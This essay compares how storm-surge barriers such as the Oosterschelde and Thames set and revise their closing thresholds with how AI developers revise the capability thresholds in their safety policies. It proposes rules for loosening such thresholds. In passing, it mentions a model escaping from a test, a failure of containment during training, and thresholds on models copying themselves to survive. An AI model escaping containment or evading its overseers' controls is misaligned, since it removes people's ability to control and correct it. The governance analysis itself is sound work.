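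**4. Set a rule for closing again.** For at least a month after a restart, the company should treat another incident as likely, keeping responders on call, lowering the alert threshold and delaying the next increase in scale. After any escape or any failure of the stopping mechanism, it should immediately return the work to the last stage that ran without incident. If the automatic stop does not confirm within a few minutes that the run has ended, the person on call should end it by hand before investigating why.

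## Maintaining the gate and revising its threshold

The Oosterschelde barrier closes about once a year, and its maintenance crews rely on having the summer free. Sea-level rise will make closures more frequent and interrupt that summer work. If the threshold stays at 3 m, the gates may have to close dozens of times a year by the end of the century. AI developers have a similar problem on a much shorter timescale, because thresholds they wrote for hypothetical models in 2023 now apply to models they are releasing, and they have sometimes responded by changing the rules.

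### From once a year to every tide

The Thames Barrier closed 63 times in its first 20 years and 130 times in the next 20. *Rapid Acceleration in the Number of Closures of Storm Surge Barriers* (Haigh, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often the Thames and Oosterschelde barriers will have to close up to 2150.

The researchers built 500 artificial records for each barrier, each with about 705 high waters a year. They calculated each high water by adding the tide, a surge drawn at random from a statistical model of past surges, and the average sea level, which came from measurements and from projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For London they also included the flow of the river, sampled from past years. They then counted the high waters that would require a closure. Because operators act on forecasts, the researchers lowered the threshold to allow for forecast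 error. At the Oosterschelde, an allowance of 0.2 m lowers the threshold from 3.00 m to 2.80 m, and every high water above that level counts as a closure.

The method reproduces past closures well, giving an average of 31 for the Oosterschelde barrier between 1986 and mid-2024, which is the actual number, and 217 for the Thames Barrier, which closed 221 times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Haigh and colleagues chose the allowances that gave the best match (0.11 m and 0.19 m), and they acknowledge that the allowance is essentially a tuning parameter. Chance also has a large effect over 38 years, as the method's individual records for the Oosterschelde ranged from 14 closures to 50.

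For each emissions scenario, the researchers used a fairly high estimate of sea-level rise, which the sea has about a one in six chance of exceeding. The high-end scenario is an unlikely case with rapid loss of polar ice. These are the average closures per year if the thresholds do not change:

| Scenario | Sea-level rise at the Oosterschelde by 2100 | Oosterschelde, 2040s | Oosterschelde, 2090s | Thames, 2040s | Thames, 2090s |
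|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | 0.66 m | 2.5 | 16 | 24 | 108 |
| Medium emissions | 0.85 m | 2.7 | 44 | 26 | 180 |
| High emissions | 1.12 m | 3.1 | 135 | 31 | 298 |
| High-end | 2.13 m | 5.3 | 654 | 49 | 646 |

The Oosterschelde figures are probably too high, because the projections use an allowance of 0.2 m for both barriers. With 0.1 m, the high-emissions figures fall from 3.1 to 1.9 and from 135 to 86. Better forecasts would therefore prevent many closures, but only temporarily. Cutting the forecast error by 10 cm has the same effect as lowering the sea by 10 cm, and in the high-emissions scenario the sea rises that much in five to ten years.

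In these projections, the number of Oosterschelde barrier closures doubles with roughly every 13 cm of sea-level rise, and eventually closures no longer require a storm. The tide table lists a high water of 2.04 m for 5 January 2026, an ordinary spring tide. If the sea level were a metre higher, the same tide would pass the closing threshold in calm weather.

At 44 closures a year, a barrier that fails to close once in 100 attempts would fail every two or three years, though mostly during high waters that the dikes could hold back. The estuary would lose about 6% of its tides. At 654 closures a year it would lose 93%, which would in effect make the barrier the dam that Parliament rejected in the 1970s.

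### A shrinking maintenance season

Rijkswaterstaat does its maintenance projects on the Oosterschelde barrier between 1 April and 1 October. In 2025 it worked on about 45 projects, from replacing the fire alarms to refitting the cylinders of the machinery that moves the gates. The crews refit four of the 126 cylinders a year, so refitting them all would take more than 31 years. Astrid Ghering-van Duijn, who manages the barrier, says they need to refit eight a year, which would take just under 16 years, and that they will probably have to start again after that. Painting the gates took ten years, and the first ones already need another coat.

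The barrier needs this much maintenance at about one closure a year, and each closure adds wear and inspections. At the present pace, the work would reach the last cylinder in the 2050s, when Haigh and colleagues project four to seven closures a year, or 17 in the high-end scenario.

More closures will also come in summer. Every storm closure of the Oosterschelde barrier so far has fallen between September and March. In 2020, the Thames Barrier closed in May for the first time. In one simulated record for the Thames Barrier, closures occur in every month from about 2050 with high emissions, 2070 with medium emissions and 2090 with low emissions. Summer closures interrupt repairs. Some barriers are also out of service for weeks during major maintenance, so a summer surge could arrive when a gate cannot close.

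Crews also have to stop work at water levels well below the closing threshold. At the Maeslant barrier the limit is 1.70 m above NAP, because at that level waves and ship wakes reach the places where people work. Rijkswaterstaat staff have developed a tool that uses 50 forecasts of the coming high waters, each based on slightly different weather, to calculate the chance that the water will pass this limit. Work can go ahead if the chance over the next three days is at most 1%.

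Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues, in *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model*, tested the tool in 2025 on 5,802 daily forecasts from 2008 to 2023. The water stayed below the limit for the next three days in 4,910 cases. They also tried less cautious settings:

| Highest chance at which work can go ahead | Safe periods lost to false alarms | Unsafe periods in which work could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
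| 1% | 1,626 | 1 |
| 10% | 667 | 36 |
| 50% | 121 | 287 |

The current threshold of 1% wastes a third of the safe periods. Raising it to 10% would gain 27 safe periods for each additional dangerous one, which might be worthwhile if crews check every new forecast and can leave quickly. Raising it further, from 10% to 50%, would gain only about two safe periods for each additional dangerous one.

The tool could also help crews schedule maintenance during calm spells in winter. Rijkswaterstaat does no maintenance at the Maeslant barrier in the storm season, although the water often stays below the limit for long periods. Crews working in winter would have to be able to get the barrier ready again before a storm.

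But forecasts help only when there are calm periods to find. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues simulated a 60 cm rise in sea level by lowering the limit to 1.10 m. The share of three-day periods that were safe fell from 85% to 10%, and the tool identified only 38 of them in 16 years. With that much sea-level rise, crews would need raised access to the machinery or different working methods.

### Three options when closures multiply

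The Dutch could raise the threshold and accept more water in the estuary, strengthen the dikes around it, or replace the barrier. Raising the threshold is cheap and takes effect at once. But Vereeke and colleagues found in 1991 that any threshold above 3 m failed the safety standard. Unless the barrier leaks less or the standard has changed enough to allow a higher threshold, the Dutch would have to strengthen the dikes first. The plan for an open inlet included 145 km of them.

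London intends to combine the first two options. For planning purposes, the Environment Agency limits the Thames Barrier to an average of 50 closures a year so that it remains reliable and ships can pass, but the agency will exceed the limit if the city is in danger. It plans to raise the defences upstream by up to half a metre by 2050 and by another half metre by 2090. In a high-emissions simulation by Haigh and colleagues, raising the threshold by half a metre in 2050 and closing less often for high river flow brought closures back to their historical average. Closures rose to 50 a year again shortly before 2090. After the second half-metre increase, they reached that limit shortly before 2120, in about 30 years instead of 40.

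The Oosterschelde barrier could also be made to leak less when closed. *Impact of high-end sea level rise scenarios on storm surge barriers* (op ’t Landt, 2018), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, estimates that the barrier can meet its legal safety standard until the sea has risen 0.90 m, around 2093. Reducing the gaps to 600 m², about half their present area, and adjusting how the barrier closes would raise that limit to 1.30 m.

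The barrier could meet that standard and still fail to keep the estuary tidal, which is its other purpose. In Haigh and colleagues' medium-emissions scenario, the sea has risen about 0.9 m by the first decade of the next century, and the barrier closes 87 times a year. At 1.3 m it closes more than 400 times a year, or on more than half of all high waters. A decision about the estuary may therefore be necessary well before the barrier becomes unsafe.

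Replacing a barrier takes the longest to prepare for. London expects to replace its barrier or give it a major upgrade by 2070, and the Dutch expect to replace the Maeslant barrier between 2070 and 2100. Haigh and colleagues add that some places may ultimately need a permanent dam.

The people who operate the gates make none of these decisions. Dutch law sets the safety standard, a minister sets the closing threshold, and the Operations Team applies it. In London, the Environment Agency reviews its plan every five years and updates it fully every ten, regardless of any storm in progress. It uses ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of closures. The agency has brought forward the two rounds of defence raising that were planned for 2065 and 2100.

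### When every new model passes the threshold

OpenAI says it published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before models approached the abilities it described. Less than three years later, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models had reached High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had designated Astra as its first Critical model. Unless OpenAI changes the Critical threshold, every later model that is at least as capable will pass it too.

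A developer in this position has much the same options as a barrier's owner. It can raise the threshold, strengthen the defences behind it so that crossing it is less dangerous, or stop building models that cross it. The High threshold is already an example of the second option, because its safeguards are now a routine part of releasing a frontier model. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but it means that crossing the threshold is no longer unusual.

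Halting is harder to make routine. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined levels of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI's first framework (2023) also barred the company from continuing to develop a model that was still Critical after safeguards.

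The commitments have changed several times since:

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Keeps the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but drops fixed tests in favour of a reasoned case that a model is far enough from the threshold |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system |
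| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the general commitment to pause and makes its commitments to delay depend on competitors |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announces that it will revise the framework |

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive defended the 2026 change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

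#### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes its threshold for automating AI research:

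- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

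If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and could not say that everyone else was safe. Yet Anthropic would lose the most by halting in such a race, and a commitment to halt would matter most there. In cases the commitments don't cover, the policy says only that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", which is not a promise, though Anthropic did delay its next training runs in late 2026.

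#### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, these safeguards apply during development "irrespective of deployment plans". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a critical commentary, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide.

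OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI says it would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's safeguards.

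Part of this clause is justified. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding OpenAI's model prevents less harm, so the cost-loss rule gives a higher threshold for closing. But a rival's release doesn't reduce the damage OpenAI's own model could do by escaping from a test. The clause would be better if it applied only to misuse that someone could easily carry out with another company's model.

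The clause could also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI blocks 90% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, so the main obstacle to such a cut is its own assessment of the overall risk. If a third developer then treated 60% as the standard, it could relax its safeguards too.

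#### The rewrite of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the framework dates from 2023. The obvious additions are monitoring and containment during training, which failed in July.

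Responsibility for the revision is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to deployment, but OpenAI had apparently not yet published a finished framework.

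### Correcting a threshold or avoiding it

The developers had good reason for some of these changes, because they wrote their first thresholds before anyone had seen a model that came close, and some of those thresholds were crude. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently, at the level it had originally described, did not require stronger safeguards. Under the revised policy, reaching that level led to more tests instead. The Dutch also corrected their threshold once they had better data, dropping the planned increase to 3.25 m.

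Anthropic has also strengthened parts of its policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's governance, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the February rewrite did not lower any existing safeguard.

But the crudeness of a threshold is a reason to redefine it, not to drop the action it triggers. When Vereeke and colleagues recalculated the closing level, the team still had to close the gates whenever the forecast reached it. Anthropic removed the general commitment to halt, mainly because of competition. It argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones do not, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. That could well be true, but it was also foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the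 commitment without an exception for it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. The timing only partly supports the charge that developers move thresholds when those thresholds would require them to stop. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it was not yet obliged to pause. But it withdrew its promise to stop as that situation began to look likely, and such a promise gives little assurance if the developer can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep.

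Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a more encouraging case, because revising it did not make it meaningless. Anthropic changed the definition in April and again in July 2026, explaining that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. This made the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic announced in November that it had reached it. The automatic consequences are weaker than a halt, however. They are mainly stronger reporting and, if Anthropic redacts much of a risk report, an outside review.

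### Rules for revising a threshold

A developer should publish the reasons for a change before it takes effect. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, but it may do so on the day the version takes effect. Sixty days' notice would give outsiders time to object. The notice should also show how the new threshold would have classified earlier models, much as Vereeke and colleagues tested different closing levels against five years of measurements. Readers should be suspicious if the only models that change category are the ones the developer is about to release.

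When a developer loosens a commitment, it should explain how it will offset the added risk. Before Rijkswaterstaat weakened the Maeslant barrier's reliability requirement, a study calculated how many kilometres of dike would have to be raised as a result. A developer that drops a commitment to halt could likewise name the monitoring or containment that will replace it and provide evidence that this reduces the risk by a similar amount.

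Nobody should loosen a threshold while a closure is pending. For an AI model, that period could begin when a test result reaches the action level and end when the developer has decided what to do with the model and completed any required pause. OpenAI announced its rewrite 11 days after concluding that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, while its largest training run was on hold. It still judged Astra by the existing threshold, which was right, but a written rule would have removed any doubt. Tightening a threshold should remain possible at any time, because an incident may show that the old one was too high.

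Loosening the threshold should also require approval from someone outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Approval could instead come from a regulator or from one of the licensed verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would create. However, an outsider may be slow or may block a sensible correction. Requiring approval only for loosening limits this problem, since the company could still tighten a threshold that was too lax without waiting for approval.

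Regular reviews would reduce the need for emergency changes. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026, so the Thames plan's five-year interval would be far too long for AI. A review every six months might be suitable. One of the indicators should be the share of new frontier models that cross each threshold. Once nearly all of them do, the review should decide whether the permanent safeguards are strong enough for such crossings to be routine. If they are not, raising the threshold would only hide the problem, and the developer should stop training such models until the safeguards are ready.
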